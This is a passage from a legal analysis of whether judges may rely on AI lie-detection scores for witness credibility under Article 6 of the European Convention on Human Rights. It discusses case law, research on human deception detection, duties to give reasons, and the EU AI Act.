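None of them came to believe that the passenger was lying. A lawyer can ask a psychologist what made her doubt a witness and whether another explanation would change her mind. The developer of a complex model may not know why it classified a witness as lying, even if he is completely open.

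The closest substitute for cross-examining the software is to experiment with it. The defence could brighten the video, remove a long pause, or use a different translation of the testimony, and see whether the score changes. If the score moves from −34 to +10 when only the lighting changes, the judge learns that lighting affects it. A stable score proves less, because software can make the same mistake every time. The defence therefore needs access to the exact version of the software that produced the score, as well as someone to question.

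The problem can arise again on appeal, as in Anna Maria Ciccone v. Italy, the European Court of Human Rights case about experts whom an appeal court refused to summon. Suppose the developer admits at the driver's trial that the software often flags nervous people, and the judge acquits the driver. If the appeal court reads the transcript, decides the admission was unimportant and convicts the driver, he will have had no chance to ask the developer how often the error occurs.

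### Trade secrets

Developers may refuse to reveal how their software works because competitors could copy it. In State v. Loomis, the Wisconsin case about a risk score, the defendant complained that the company kept its method secret. The court replied that he could check the information used in the score, such as his criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire. The passenger could not check a measurement of her voice or face in this way, because there is no public record to compare it with.

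Article 6 does not give an absolute right to disclosure. In Yalçınkaya, the Court listed national security, the need to keep police methods secret and the rights of other people as possible reasons for withholding evidence. Restrictions must be strictly necessary, and the national court must make up for the difficulties they cause the defence. A developer's commercial interest might count as another person's right, but it seems a weaker reason than protecting an informant's life. The state also chose to buy the product and could have bought one that was open to inspection.

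A judge may protect both interests by letting a defence expert examine the software under a duty of confidentiality. If the developer refuses this, it could run tests chosen by the defence and hand over the results. External audits, which Gless lists among the principles in a 2018 Council of Europe charter on AI in courts, could also help. But an audit of the product would not show whether the police had used the wrong recording or threshold for the passenger. If the defence has no way to test an important score, it is safest for the judge not to rely on it.

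### Who pays for the defence expert?

Access to the software is of little use to a driver who can't afford an expert. The police can spread the cost of a tool over thousands of cases, but he would have to pay for a whole analysis to use in one. Article 6 provides for a free lawyer in some cases, but it does not mention a free expert. The Strasbourg Court also said in Yalçınkaya that a national court need not order an expert opinion merely because a party asks for one. The national court must still respond to the request properly, and a refusal would be hard to justify if the prosecution's case depended on the score.

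The judge could appoint an expert for both sides, provided that the expert is neutral. In Bönisch v. Austria (1985), the court's expert had written the reports that led to the prosecution, and he had a stronger position at the trial than the expert who supported the defence. The Strasbourg Court found a breach of equality of arms. Appointing an employee of the company that sold the software to the police would raise a similar objection.

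### Secret scoring and silent defendants

The police could analyse the passenger's interview without telling her. If they used the score only to decide how hard to question her, the driver might never learn about it. The broad duty of disclosure suggests he should be told, at least if the score could help his defence, but he can't enforce the duty if he has no reason to suspect a score exists. The passenger is not a party to the trial, so her own complaint would probably come under Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life.

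A defendant who stays silent gives a text-based system nothing to analyse, but a camera could still record his face while the cyclist testifies. In P.G. and J.H. v. the United Kingdom (2001), the police secretly recorded the voices of two suspects who had refused to provide samples. The Strasbourg Court found a breach of Article 8 because the recording at the police station had no basis in law, but it did not find the trial unfair. It compared the voice samples to blood or hair samples, which the right not to incriminate oneself does not cover.

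The police wanted those samples to identify who was speaking on another recording. Software that is supposed to detect guilty knowledge in a silent defendant's face would be used to find out what he has chosen not to tell the court, so the comparison with blood or hair is much weaker. A prosecutor could argue that a judge may notice the defendant's expression anyway. But if the judge used a score for that expression as evidence of guilt, the defendant could no longer avoid giving evidence against himself by staying silent.

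## What must the judgment say about the score?

The driver's lawyer may have obtained the software's error rates and argued that the passenger's score proves very little, but this achieves nothing if the judge can ignore the argument. Article 6 does not mention reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights treats a reasoned judgment as part of a fair hearing. According to the Court's guide to criminal cases, reasons are meant to show the parties that they have been heard, oblige judges to rely on objective arguments, and help the losing side to appeal.

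A court must deal with the essential issues and give a "specific and explicit reply" to arguments that are decisive for the outcome, but it does not have to answer every argument in detail. How much it has to write depends on the type of decision and the circumstances of the case.

### Arguments that could change the result

Eusebio Ruiz Torija had rented a bar in Madrid since 1960. In 1988 his landlord sued to evict him, claiming that having someone else's gaming machines in the bar amounted to unauthorised subletting. Ruiz Torija argued mainly that the machines were lawful. At the end of his defence he added that the landlord had missed the 15-year time limit for suing. The first court ruled for Ruiz Torija without discussing the time limit. The appeal court ruled for the landlord and did not mention it either.

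In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), the Strasbourg Court found a breach by eight votes to one. Ruiz Torija had made the argument clearly and supported it with evidence. If it was correct, the landlord had to lose. Spain's Constitutional Court had treated the appeal court's silence as an implied rejection. The Strasbourg Court disagreed, because the time limit and the subletting were separate legal questions. Without a reply, nobody could tell whether the appeal court had overlooked the argument or rejected it and, if it had rejected it, why.

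Ruiz Torija's argument may well have been bad. Spain had legalised gaming machines only in 1977, eleven years before the landlord sued, and he relied partly on older amusements such as jukeboxes and table football. The Strasbourg Court did not examine whether he was right, because it considered that a matter for the national courts.

On the same day, the Court decided *Hiro Balani v. Spain* (1994). Rita Hiro Balani was defending a trade mark for watches against a Japanese company. She argued, among other things, that she owned an older Spanish mark, registered in 1934, which took priority over the name the company had registered in Japan in 1951. Spain's Supreme Court ruled for the company without mentioning this argument. The Spanish government pointed out that the Supreme Court had already rejected it in another case between the same parties, but the Strasbourg Court still found a breach.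 By analogy, a judge who explained in an earlier trial why the software was reliable would still have to answer the driver's objections to it.

Judge Bernhardt dissented in both cases. He asked who decides whether an argument is important, and thought an international court should intervene only if a national court has more or less obviously overlooked an essential one. His concern is fair if the defence files forty technical objections to a minor piece of evidence, but it has less force if the score is the only reason for disbelieving the only defence witness. A challenge to the software could then plainly change the verdict.

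The duty to give reasons can also apply to procedural requests. In Gondert v. Germany, decided in late 2025, the Strasbourg Court found a breach because Germany's Federal Court of Justice gave no reasons for refusing to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice (ACA-Europe, *Flash News CEDH No 8 25*).

### An X-ray that disappeared

*Zayidov v. Azerbaijan (No. 3)* (2023) shows how the duty applies to key evidence in a criminal trial. Ganimat Zayidov edited an opposition newspaper in Baku. In November 2007 he had a fight outside his office with a man who then went to hospital. Zayidov said the authorities had staged the incident to punish him for his articles. The trial court sentenced him to four years in prison, three and a half of them for causing "moderate harm to health".

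That charge depended on an expert report that the man had a fractured cheekbone. The experts relied on an image he had obtained from a clinic and did not X-ray him themselves. The image disappeared from the file before the trial court could see it. Zayidov argued that it probably showed someone else. He asked the court to obtain the image, question a doctor who had treated the man, and order a new scan. The court refused the first two requests without giving reasons. It refused the scan because the man objected to an X-ray, and did not consider another type of scan.

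The experts had also classified a bruise as moderate harm. Health ministry guidelines required the effects of moderate harm to last at least 21 days, but the bruise had gone after about 14. The trial court did not respond to this argument either.

The Strasbourg Court said it could not assess the evidence in place of the national courts. It found a breach because Zayidov had no effective opportunity to challenge the key evidence and the national courts refused most of his requests without adequate reasons. The trial court also failed to explain why he should not have the benefit of the doubt about the missing image.

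A report on the passenger's honesty could have a similar weakness if the judge has never watched the recording the software analysed. If the driver's lawyer argues that the police uploaded a badly lit or incomplete video, the judge should explain why the score is still reliable. The Turkish courts' failure to answer such objections was also part of the problem in the ByLock cases.

### Juries that give no reasons

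The Convention does not require jurors to explain their verdicts. But in Taxquet v. Belgium (2010), the Strasbourg Court held that the accused and the public must be able to understand the verdict. Safeguards such as the judge's directions to the jury, precise questions for the jurors, and a right of appeal can make up for the lack of reasons.

Taxquet stood trial with seven others for more than two months over the murder of a Belgian politician. The presiding judge put 32 questions to the jury, and the jurors answered yes to the four that concerned Taxquet. Because the questions had the same wording for every defendant, he could not tell which evidence had convinced the jury or what part it thought he had played. The Court found a breach and added that, without reasons, it could not determine whether the conviction was based on information from an anonymous witness, whom Taxquet had been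 unable to question.

The Court had rejected a similar complaint from Maurice Papon, whose French jury had answered 768 questions. In Lhermitte v. Belgium (2016), expert opinions conflicted with the jury's findings, but the Court found no breach because the trial as a whole let the accused understand the verdict.

If a jury tried the driver, the questions put to it would probably cover the offence and not the passenger's honesty, so even a long list of answers might not show whether the jurors had relied on the score. The judge could explain the software's error rates and tell the jurors that they were free to disregard the score. The driver would then know what guidance they had received, but not whether they had followed it.

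### Adequate reasons can still be wrong

The Strasbourg Court mainly checks whether the national court answered the important arguments, not whether its answers were right. It makes a narrow exception for decisions that contain no reasons or rest on an obvious factual or legal error amounting to a "denial of justice".

A judge might write, "The defence says that the software makes mistakes. But it is right 67% of the time, so the passenger was probably lying." The judge has answered the objection but confused the tool's accuracy with the chance that the passenger lied, which was only 34% in the earlier example with a 20% base rate. The driver could argue that this was an obvious error, but the Strasbourg Court might see only a disagreement about how much weight the evidence deserved. The judgment could therefore comply with the duty to give reasons even though the judge disbelieved the passenger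 because of a statistical mistake.

Written reasons still help, because a national appeal court can use them to find and correct the mistake. Article 6 generally allows an appeal court to adopt the lower court's reasons, which would let the mistake stand. But if the driver explicitly objects to using the score as evidence, the appeal court cannot rely on the score without answering his objection.

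As in Terra Woningen, finding a breach did not mean that the losing party should have won. The Strasbourg Court refused Ruiz Torija the almost 30 million pesetas he claimed for his financial losses.

### When the score is decisive, partial or unmentioned

Suppose the judge must acquit the driver if the passenger may be telling the truth, and the score is the only reason to disbelieve her. If the driver argues that the software wrongly flags 45% of honest people, the judge has to answer, because without the score the judge would have to acquit. A useful answer would explain why this score is convincing despite the error rate, which would be hard to do with today's tools. Judge Mizaras similarly wants judges to explain why an AI output convinces them.

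What the judge must write is less clear if the score is one factor among several. The judge might find the passenger unreliable because of her friendship with the driver, her changed account and the score "taken together". If her changed account alone would have been enough for that finding, the judge may need only one sentence on the software. If the judge would have believed her without the score, the judge needs to answer the driver's objections fully. Readers cannot tell which is true unless the judge explains how much weight the score had.

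The hardest situation is when the judge has seen the score but does not mention it. The judgment might rely only on the passenger's changed account, and its text would be the same whether the judge thought the score was worthless or read her police interview with more suspicion because of it.

*Ruiz Torija* is of limited help here. The Strasbourg Court criticised the national court for leaving an argument unanswered, which made it unclear what that court had thought, but it did so because the argument would have been decisive. If a judgment gives other reasons and doesn't mention the score, the score looks unimportant. The driver would have to show that it mattered, and he couldn't do that from the judgment.

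The defendant would have a better case if the prosecution had relied on the score at trial and he had objected in writing, because the judge would then have ignored an open dispute. If the judge consulted the software privately, the defendant could not have objected.

### Two invented passages

The following two passages are invented. In both, as in the earlier example, the passenger has changed her account and the developer's expert has admitted that the software flags 45% of honest people. The defence has argued that this error rate makes the score nearly worthless and that the passenger was in shock when she first spoke to the police.

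The first passage relies on the score:

> The court does not believe the passenger. Software analysed her police interview and gave it a score of −34, which indicates deception with confidence. The court has considered the defence's criticisms of the software and sees no reason to doubt the result. It therefore rejects her evidence that the light was green.

The second relies on her contradictory statements:

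> The court does not accept the passenger's evidence that the light was green. She told the police that she had been looking at her phone until the crash. In court she said that she had looked up when the car slowed down. The defence suggests that she was in shock when she spoke to the police, but she repeated her first account in a recorded interview two days later. When the court asked her about the difference, she gave no clear answer. She may be lying, or she may have come to remember a light that she did not see. In either case the court cannot rely on her. The score of −34 has very little weight, because the software flags 45% of honest people. The court would have reached the same conclusion without it.

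The first passage would probably breach Article 6 if the passenger's evidence could have led to an acquittal. The judge mentions the defence's criticisms but does not answer them, so a reader cannot tell why the 45% error rate did not matter. The judge also has no reason other than the score for disbelieving the passenger.

The judge might save the judgment just by adding that the software also catches 73% of lies, so its result is still useful. That would be a true but incomplete reply to the defence. With those error rates, a flag raises a 50% chance that the witness is lying to only 62%, which is a weak basis for rejecting her evidence in a criminal trial. But the duty to give reasons would not necessarily prevent the judge from rejecting it on that basis.

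The second passage meets the standard. The judge answers the argument about shock, gives the passenger a chance to explain herself and says why the score has little weight. An appeal court can compare her two accounts with the recordings. The judge also recognises that the passenger might be honestly mistaken, which the first passage does not mention.

### Could the second passage be a rationalisation?

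The judge might have read the score the evening before the hearing, decided that the passenger was a liar, and then searched her interviews for a contradiction. People who describe the same event twice often change some detail, so a suspicious reader will often find one. The judge could then have written the second passage word for word and believed its last sentence.

This may do the driver little harm. The contradiction is real, and it concerns what the passenger claims to have seen. If it would be a good reason to doubt any witness, the finding is justified even if the score prompted the judge's search.

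The harm is greater if the judge would have excused the same contradiction in a witness who had no score. The judgment may hint at this. Suppose the cyclist also changed part of his account, and the judge attributed the change to shock. The driver could ask why the passenger did not get the same benefit of the doubt. The cyclist's injury might justify the difference, but the judge should be able to explain that.

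Timing may also help, because if the judge questioned the passenger about her two accounts before the prosecution filed the score, the score cannot have prompted the questions. But a judge who prepares from a file containing the score will usually have seen it before questioning her, so timing will often be inconclusive.

The Strasbourg Court does not normally try to discover a judge's private motives. It can examine the written reasons and how the judge handled the evidence, and the second passage would probably be acceptable on both counts.

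### Should judges have to explain more when they use AI?

Victoria Hendrickx, a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven in Belgium, considers whether judges who use AI should have to give fuller reasons. She starts from three aims of giving reasons. The first is legitimacy, because judges are often unelected and reasons show the public that their decisions are based on law rather than personal preference. The second is transparency, which lets the parties understand a decision and decide whether to appeal. The third is accountability, because public scrutiny discourages arbitrary decisions and careless thinking.

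Hendrickx argues that AI can undermine all three. Unrepresentative data or a private developer's values may influence a judgment, which damages its legitimacy. Judges cannot explain an output they do not understand. They may also hand over part of the decision to a system with no democratic authority. In her view, the damage is greatest when judges copy an output and smaller when they examine it critically and write the judgment themselves.

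She finds that the existing procedural rules leave important questions open, including whether judges must disclose that they used AI. She therefore looks to EU law, starting with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Many lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, though others dispute this. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that such an explanation must be clear enough for a layperson to check and contest the result, so disclosing the algorithm alone is not enough.

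The main difficulty is that this right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so it does not apply when a judge considers the score and then decides. Hendrickx suggests that the right might apply if judges almost never depart from the software, since their involvement would then be a formality. But the driver would first have to prove that the judge had in effect let the software decide, and he needs the explanation to find that out. The GDPR also does not cover data processing by authorities investigating or prosecuting crimes, which falls under a separate EU directive, so it is of little use in his criminal trial.

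The EU's AI Act comes closer to what he needs. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Hendrickx points out that developers have some freedom to argue that their systems are not high-risk, and that the Act leaves unclear how much technical detail people can demand. Another provision requires disclosure of some AI-generated text, but its exemption for text that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for probably covers most judgments. Both laws are also limited geographically, because the Convention binds many states outside the EU.

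Hendrickx therefore considers expanding the duty to give reasons and distinguishes two kinds of explanation. **Pragmatic explanations** describe how the judge used the system. They would include its version and known faults, why the judge chose it and when they used it, how the output affected the judge's reasoning, whether it changed their first view, and how they checked it. **Technical explanations** describe how the system works. She would always require a general account of the system and, where necessary, an explanation of why it produced the particular output.

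In the passenger's case, a pragmatic explanation might state that the judge read the score before the hearing and then compared it with the passenger's police interviews. A technical explanation might state that the developer trained the software on trial clips and that a pause in the passenger's answer contributed to the score.

Hendrickx hopes that such explanations would make judges think harder about AI outputs and rely on them less automatically. But she also sees many drawbacks:

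- Judges usually lack the training to explain complex software, and a short course is unlikely to change that.
- Methods for explaining AI give only approximations of how a system reached its output, and their results can be inconsistent.
- Long technical passages may make a judgment harder to understand.
- Explanations don't always reduce overreliance. In one study, people checking an AI-written summary preferred to trust the AI rather than work through its explanation.
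- The extra writing could use up the time that AI was supposed to save.
- Responsibility for faulty software could shift from the developer to the judge.
- Losing parties may appeal simply because they dislike the reasoning, as has happened in Brazil and Mexico, where judges have a stricter duty to give reasons.

She leaves open whether judges should have to give fuller reasons. She also discusses an alternative proposal to keep records of how an organisation chose, built and used a system, so that others can review the process even if nobody can fully explain the algorithm.

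Her case for pragmatic explanations is much stronger than her case for technical ones. A judge knows whether he or she read the score and can describe the checks that followed, and someone else may be able to verify these facts. A technical account of the software should come from the developer or an expert, whom the parties can question. The judge needs to explain only the features that affect the score's weight, such as the software's error rates and the people researchers tested it on. The second invented passage does part of this in one sentence.

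The workload objection is also weaker for credibility scores than for software that sorts files or finds precedents, because a judge who has no time to explain why a score deserves weight probably has no time to assess it either.

Judges may be unable to answer some of the pragmatic questions reliably. Hendrickx would ask them whether the system changed their initial assessment, but a judge who read the score first has no initial assessment to compare. Even a judge who formed a view beforehand may not notice how the score altered it. Hendrickx herself doubts whether asking judges what they would have decided without AI would make them think more critically.

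She also describes the European duty to give reasons as formal and minimal, which is fair for many civil cases but understates what *Zayidov* requires. In that case, the Strasbourg Court expected the national courts to test serious challenges to key evidence, not just acknowledge them.

Her proposal would require judges to disclose that they "use" an AI system, but a judge who reads a score and decides to ignore it may honestly believe that he or she has not used it, and so not mention it. A better rule would require judges to disclose every credibility score they have seen, even if they gave it no weight. Disclosure would not show how far the score had influenced them, but the driver would at least know there was something to challenge.

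## If judges are poor at spotting lies, why must they decide for themselves?

The case for relying on the software starts with how badly people detect lies without it. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people judged, without training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

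In the earlier example of 1,000 witnesses, 200 of whom are lying, people with this record would disbelieve 94 of the liars and 312 of the honest witnesses. The imaginary tool that is right 67% of the time would catch 40 more liars and wrongly accuse 48 fewer honest people. A judge who replaced the tool's answer with a personal impression would make the court's findings worse, just as people in Kleinberg and Verschuere's experiment lost nearly all of the software's advantage when they could freely overrule it. The judge's independence would be little comfort to a driver who went to prison because the judge misread his passenger.

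### Are judges better at it than other people?

Bond and DePaulo found 19 studies in which professionals and other people judged the same statements, and the professionals did no better. The professionals included police officers, psychiatrists, customs officials and auditors as well as judges, so the result is better evidence about professional experience in general than about judges. *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?* (Aamodt and Custer, 2006) reviewed 108 studies and found no significant link between accuracy and experience, age or confidence. The two reviews came out in the same year and probably share many studies, so the second adds less support than its size suggests.

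Averages could hide a few people who are good at spotting lies. *Would you believe it?* (Leggatt, 2022) describes a later analysis in which Bond and DePaulo looked for them. Across 88 studies, the gap between the best and worst observers averaged 44.38 percentage points, close to the 44.18 that luck alone would have produced.

Speakers, on the other hand, differ a great deal in how honest they seem. According to Leggatt, seeming honest had more than twice as much effect on whether observers believed a speaker as telling the truth did. The psychologist Tim Levine showed people videos of honest-looking and shifty-looking speakers, some telling the truth and some lying. Observers were typically right 70 to 80% of the time about honest-looking truth-tellers and shifty-looking liars, but only 30 to 40% of the time about shifty-looking truth-tellers and honest-looking liars. The most experienced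 US government agents he tested did worst with honest-looking liars, who fooled them 85% of the time.

A witness with a lot at stake also tends to look less honest. In the studies Bond and DePaulo reviewed, people watching silent video thought 54% of speakers with no particular motive were truthful, but only 47% of speakers who badly wanted to be believed. Whether the speakers were lying seems to have made little difference. The passenger, who is trying to keep a friend out of prison, has a strong motive to be believed even if every word is true.

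Later research found a similar problem with honest mistakes. Raver, Lindholm and Alm (2025), in *Non-verbal cues in eyewitness testimonies do not predict accuracy or credibility assessments*, studied 36 people who had watched a film of an assault and then described it as well as they could. Across 680 statements, gestures, gaze and facial expressions did not reliably predict whether a statement was correct. Observers also rated witnesses who testified in a second language as less credible, although they were as accurate as the native speakers.

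### What senior judges say about demeanour

English judges doubted that they could judge honesty from demeanour long before most of this research. Lord Justice Scrutton said in 1922 that he had never been able to tell whether a witness speaking through an interpreter was truthful. In 1973 Mr Justice MacKenna pointed out that a hesitant witness may be inventing an answer or just being careful, and said he relied on such signs as little as he could. Lord Bingham, whose five tests put demeanour last, asked in 1985 what an English judge should make of a Turkish witness who gets angry when accused of lying. He concluded that relying on demeanour usually means attaching importance to "deviations from a norm when there is in truth no norm".

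In his 2018 Court of Appeal judgment in SS (Sri Lanka), Leggatt rejected a lawyer's argument that immigration judges become expert at reading witnesses from particular ethnic groups. He knew of no evidence that such groups, or people generally, share any signs that reliably separate liars from truth-tellers. Suesspicious Minds' family law blog post *Miss Demeanour and her concertina* reproduces his remarks. In Khan v General Medical Council (2021), a tribunal had believed a complainant partly because she was "adamant". Mr Justice Knowles called reliance on confident demeanour "a discredited method of judicial decision making", according to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021).

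The legal profession has not settled whether demeanour helps in judging honesty. When Leggatt polled about 200 people before his lecture, 85% said demeanour may offer important information about honesty. He also compared two Family Court judgments given a few days apart in July 2022, each on whether a father had injured his baby. One judge declined to infer anything from the father's manner, while the other apparently gave substantial weight to her impression that the father was "wholly believable".

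### Is the observer weak, or the evidence?

These doubts support the case for software only if people fail because they overlook good evidence. If a lying face and an honest face are nearly the same, a camera will also record little that distinguishes them. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested these two explanations, and the research that Pfründer and colleagues cite favours the second explanation. One review that Leggatt describes examined 158 possible signs of lying and found only weak links or none. Almost two-thirds of people in a survey of 75 countries named avoiding eye contact as a sign of lying, but the review found that its link to lying was close to zero.

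Software may still detect lies better than people do, because it can combine many weak signs more consistently. But its advantage is small on video unlike the material it was trained on. The systems built by Zhang and by Huang and their colleagues averaged 57% and 60% on new collections, a few points above the human average. Text classifiers have done better, but mostly on statements unlike testimony.

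Accuracy alone is also an odd standard for deciding whom to believe. Among the 1,000 witnesses, the tool with 67% accuracy makes 330 mistakes and people make 418. A court that believed everyone would make only 200, though it would never catch a liar. When so few witnesses lie, neither the tool's flag nor a judge's impression is good enough on its own to decide whether to believe a witness.

### What a judge has besides the witness's face

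The main difference between these experiments and a trial, as Bond and DePaulo point out, is that participants had to decide on the spot, from one statement, with no chance to find out more. When researchers asked people how they had discovered real lies, they rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. They had usually discovered the lie days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from other people.

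A judge can check a witness's account against other evidence, which a participant in a lie-detection experiment usually cannot do. In SS (Sri Lanka), the first judge rejected a man's asylum claim because his account conflicted with verifiable facts and with what he had told officials and doctors. According to Bond Solon, a witness-training company, Mr Justice Cotter called cross-examination the gold standard for testing alleged lies and said that assessing witnesses "is not a beauty parade", in a case where a claimant and his wife had lied to inflate his compensation.

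Cross-examination helps only if there is something to check the answers against. Leggatt reports that observers' accuracy did not improve with longer interviews and did not depend on whether they asked the questions themselves. The judge may therefore learn nothing from watching the passenger answer questions for an hour. It may be much more useful to ask her why she told the police she was looking at her phone.

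This answers the 54% figure but does not provide a better one. Nobody knows how often judges with a full file are right about witnesses, because the only record of whether a witness told the truth is usually the judge's own finding. Software can also read a file. Wexler, for example, looks for contradictions between testimony and documents, which is part of what a careful judge does. The contrast with short laboratory clips is therefore not an argument against using a product like this.

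The experiments on overruling have the same limitation. Kleinberg and Verschuere's participants had only their impressions to weigh against the score, so their changes mostly made the judgments worse. A judge who rejects the software's flag because two cameras show a green light is using better evidence than the software had. A duty of independent assessment is therefore most likely to cause wrong findings where there are no cameras, documents or earlier statements, and the judge overrules a sound score because the witness seemed nice. Even then, the judge must examine the score but need not prefer the impression, so a judge who knows how unreliable impressions are can limit the damage.

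### Whose mistakes are easier to correct?

In *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI*, Lopes (2025) disputes the argument that biased software is no worse than biased judges. She argues that people who must justify a decision often adjust their thinking to fit the reasons they give, and that software has no such check. Software also repeats its errors on a large scale and out of sight, she argues. Her example is Horizon, the accounting system whose faulty data led the British Post Office to wrongly prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015.

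Horizon shows what can happen when many courts trust the same computer system, although it was not AI and did not judge anyone's honesty. A judge who distrusts nervous witnesses harms those who appear in that courtroom, but a tool with the same fault would harm nervous witnesses in every court across the country that used it. If a case were retried before another judge, the tool would produce the same score.

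Human mistakes repeat too, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. In *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (2018), observers were right only 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The observers did not differ reliably in skill, but the speakers differed very consistently in how easy they were to read. An honest witness who looks shifty to one judge will therefore probably look shifty to others.

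Appeals are a weaker remedy than the argument assumes. Solicitors Journal's *Singh v Bains* reports a dispute over half the shares in a retail company, in which the Court of Appeal criticised parts of the trial judge's method but upheld his finding that the claimant was unreliable. The court said that an appeal court is at a significant disadvantage when findings on credibility come partly from demeanour observed over days of evidence. The claimant had also given several inconsistent accounts, so the finding was probably sound. But the same deference would protect a judge who had misread a witness's demeanour. A fault in software, once found, is easier to correct everywhere at once, and researchers can rerun old cases to see whom it affected.

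The remaining argument concerns the trial itself. If the judge tells the passenger that her two accounts don't match, she can explain why before the judgment, but she has no useful way to explain herself to a program that has measured her pauses.

### Fairness apart from accuracy

Suppose records show that 95% of drivers charged after crashes at a certain junction are guilty. A court that convicted all of them without a hearing would be right more often than many courts that listen carefully, but hardly anyone would call those trials fair. The comparison is not exact, because a credibility score is based on the individual witness, but it shows that a court owes the accused more than a high rate of correct results.

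Lopes draws on research into how people judge legal procedures. The psychologist Tom Tyler identified four things people look for: a chance to put their side (voice), an authority that is trying to be fair (trust), respectful treatment as a full member of society (standing), and even-handedness (neutrality). People who think a procedure was fair are more willing to accept the decision, even when they lose. Lopes links these four expectations to Article 6 and argues that AI can damage perceptions of fairness in ways that human judging does not.

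Judges should decide for themselves so that a driver facing prison can ask why the court disbelieved his witness, and get an answer from someone who has considered the matter and takes responsibility for it. This is a better reason for real independence than perceived fairness, because Chen and colleagues found that even a token human review can make an algorithm's decision seem fair. If the only aim were to satisfy litigants, a judge could simply glance at the score and approve it.

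### The right to a human judge

Zou and Lefley (2025), in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights*, base a similar claim on human dignity. They ask whether AI could replace judges, which Article 6 does not mention. They treat dignity as a principle for interpreting the Convention, one that includes protection from dehumanisation. A litigant judged by a machine risks not being heard and not receiving human judgment or empathy. They conclude that Article 6, read in this "thicker" way, strongly suggests that human judges must stay at the core of the process.

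Farooqui (2026), in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human"), wants the law to state this right expressly, so that a human judge would make or supervise every final decision about a person's rights. He notes that the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe has called for a right to a human judge at all stages of proceedings, and that a UN expert on judicial independence has said the right to an independent tribunal requires access to a human judge. None of this binds the Strasbourg Court, which has not decided the point.

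Supporters of automation see a drawback in such a right. Farooqui cites Richard Susskind, a British writer on legal technology, who expects online courts and AI to resolve disputes faster and more cheaply. Someone who would otherwise wait years for a hearing may value a decision more than a human judge. *Evidence of memory from brain data* more directly challenges Justice Thomas's remark that the jury is the lie detector. It asks why evidence about credibility should offend the jury system if jurors are bad at noticing lies. Jurors already hear other evidence of this kind, such as testimony about a witness's character.

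That objection succeeds against a rule that only people may say anything about honesty, but not against the claim that a person must make the final decision after considering the software's output and all the other evidence. Dignity also gives less guidance here than in Zou and Lefley's own example, because the driver would still have a human judge. The dignity argument applies to his case only if the judge adopts the score so completely that hearing the passenger becomes a formality. Human judgment can also be degrading, as when a judge hears a truthful witness but disbelieves her because of her accent.

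### If a tool were right 95% of the time

Suppose researchers showed that a tool correctly identified 95% of lies and 95% of truthful statements in real testimony, and it remained as accurate when used in court. To show this, they would need many witnesses whose honesty they could establish without relying on verdicts, for instance because a recording of the disputed event turned up later.

Among the 1,000 witnesses, the tool would flag 190 of the 200 liars and 40 of the 800 honest people. A flagged witness would have an 83% chance of lying, and one without a flag only about a 1% chance. No one could then argue that the score was unreliable in general, or that the judge's impression was just as good. A judge who rejected a flag because the passenger looked honest would make the court less accurate for no good reason.

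The judge would still have to weigh the other evidence. If the judge had watched footage from two cameras and thought there was a 1% chance that the passenger was lying, a flag from this tool, which is right 95% of the time, would raise that to only 16%, so the judge should still believe her. An honest witness could also be mistaken about the light. The driver would still need to be able to check that the police had used the right recording and threshold.

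Repeated mistakes would still be a worry, though a narrower one. Forty wrongly flagged people out of 800 is a small share. But if they are not a random selection and most have the same speech impairment, people with that impairment may find that no court believes them, however often they tell the truth.

Arguments based on responsibility and on being heard do not depend on the error rate, so they would hold even if the tool were perfect. They would make less practical difference with an accurate tool, though. A judge who had checked a tool that was 95% accurate and found nothing against its result would normally follow it, and would still be making the decision. The duty to decide independently would then cause few wrong findings, and those would come from judges who mistook independence for trusting their own instincts.

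### Less weight for demeanour, whoever reads it

Instead of relying on either a judge or software to read a witness's demeanour, a court can give demeanour little weight. Leggatt came close to this position in SS (Sri Lanka). He accepted that a judge probably cannot ignore a witness's manner altogether, but warned that giving it significant weight risks irrational or prejudiced findings. He told judges to concentrate on what the witness says and whether it fits the other evidence and the known facts.

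A family judge in Liverpool applied this in 2018. A woman was due to give evidence that her brother had abused her as a child, and he objected to any arrangement that would stop him watching her. The judge replied that he would be very cautious about the demeanour of any witness, and that the brother should be too. She gave evidence by video link.

Applied to software, this approach would treat a score based on the passenger's face or voice as demeanour evidence, with the same low standing as the judge's own impression. A judge who rejected the score because faces reveal little about honesty could not then disbelieve the passenger because she looked away. English practice has not fully adopted this approach. *Handle with care*, an article on how juries assess witnesses, cites 2020 guidance for judges under which jurors should watch a recorded interview carefully to assess the witness's manner.

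The position has little bearing on software that compares a statement with documents. Such software should be assessed by the contradictions it finds. The position also depends on present evidence. If the 95% tool existed and worked from faces, there would be good reason to give its reading of the passenger real weight, but still no good reason to trust the judge's reading.

Judges find it hardest to disregard demeanour when two people give opposite accounts of a private event and there are no records. In a 2021 family case, the Court of Appeal said that where documents are unlikely to settle the facts, a judge may consider the impression a witness made, allowing for the strain of testifying. That is understandable, because the judge has to decide somehow, but demeanour is no easier to read when other evidence is missing. The judge can still ask which account is more detailed, more consistent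 and more probable. If that leaves a reasonable doubt in a criminal trial, the accused is entitled to an acquittal, however honest the accuser looks.

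## Which rules and safeguards would keep the decision with the judge?

As of December 2026, no EU law or Council of Europe treaty expressly forbids judges from consulting a credibility score. Legislators have regulated the software, the use of personal data, and AI in courts generally. Article 6 applies alongside these rules, so the driver can rely on it even where they don't help him.

### Lie detectors under the EU AI Act

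The AI Act bans a few uses of AI and allows many others on conditions. It does not ban lie detection, because its ban on inferring people's emotions covers only workplaces and schools. Lie detection is instead among the "high-risk" uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include police "polygraphs or similar tools", police software for evaluating evidence, and software that helps judges interpret facts.

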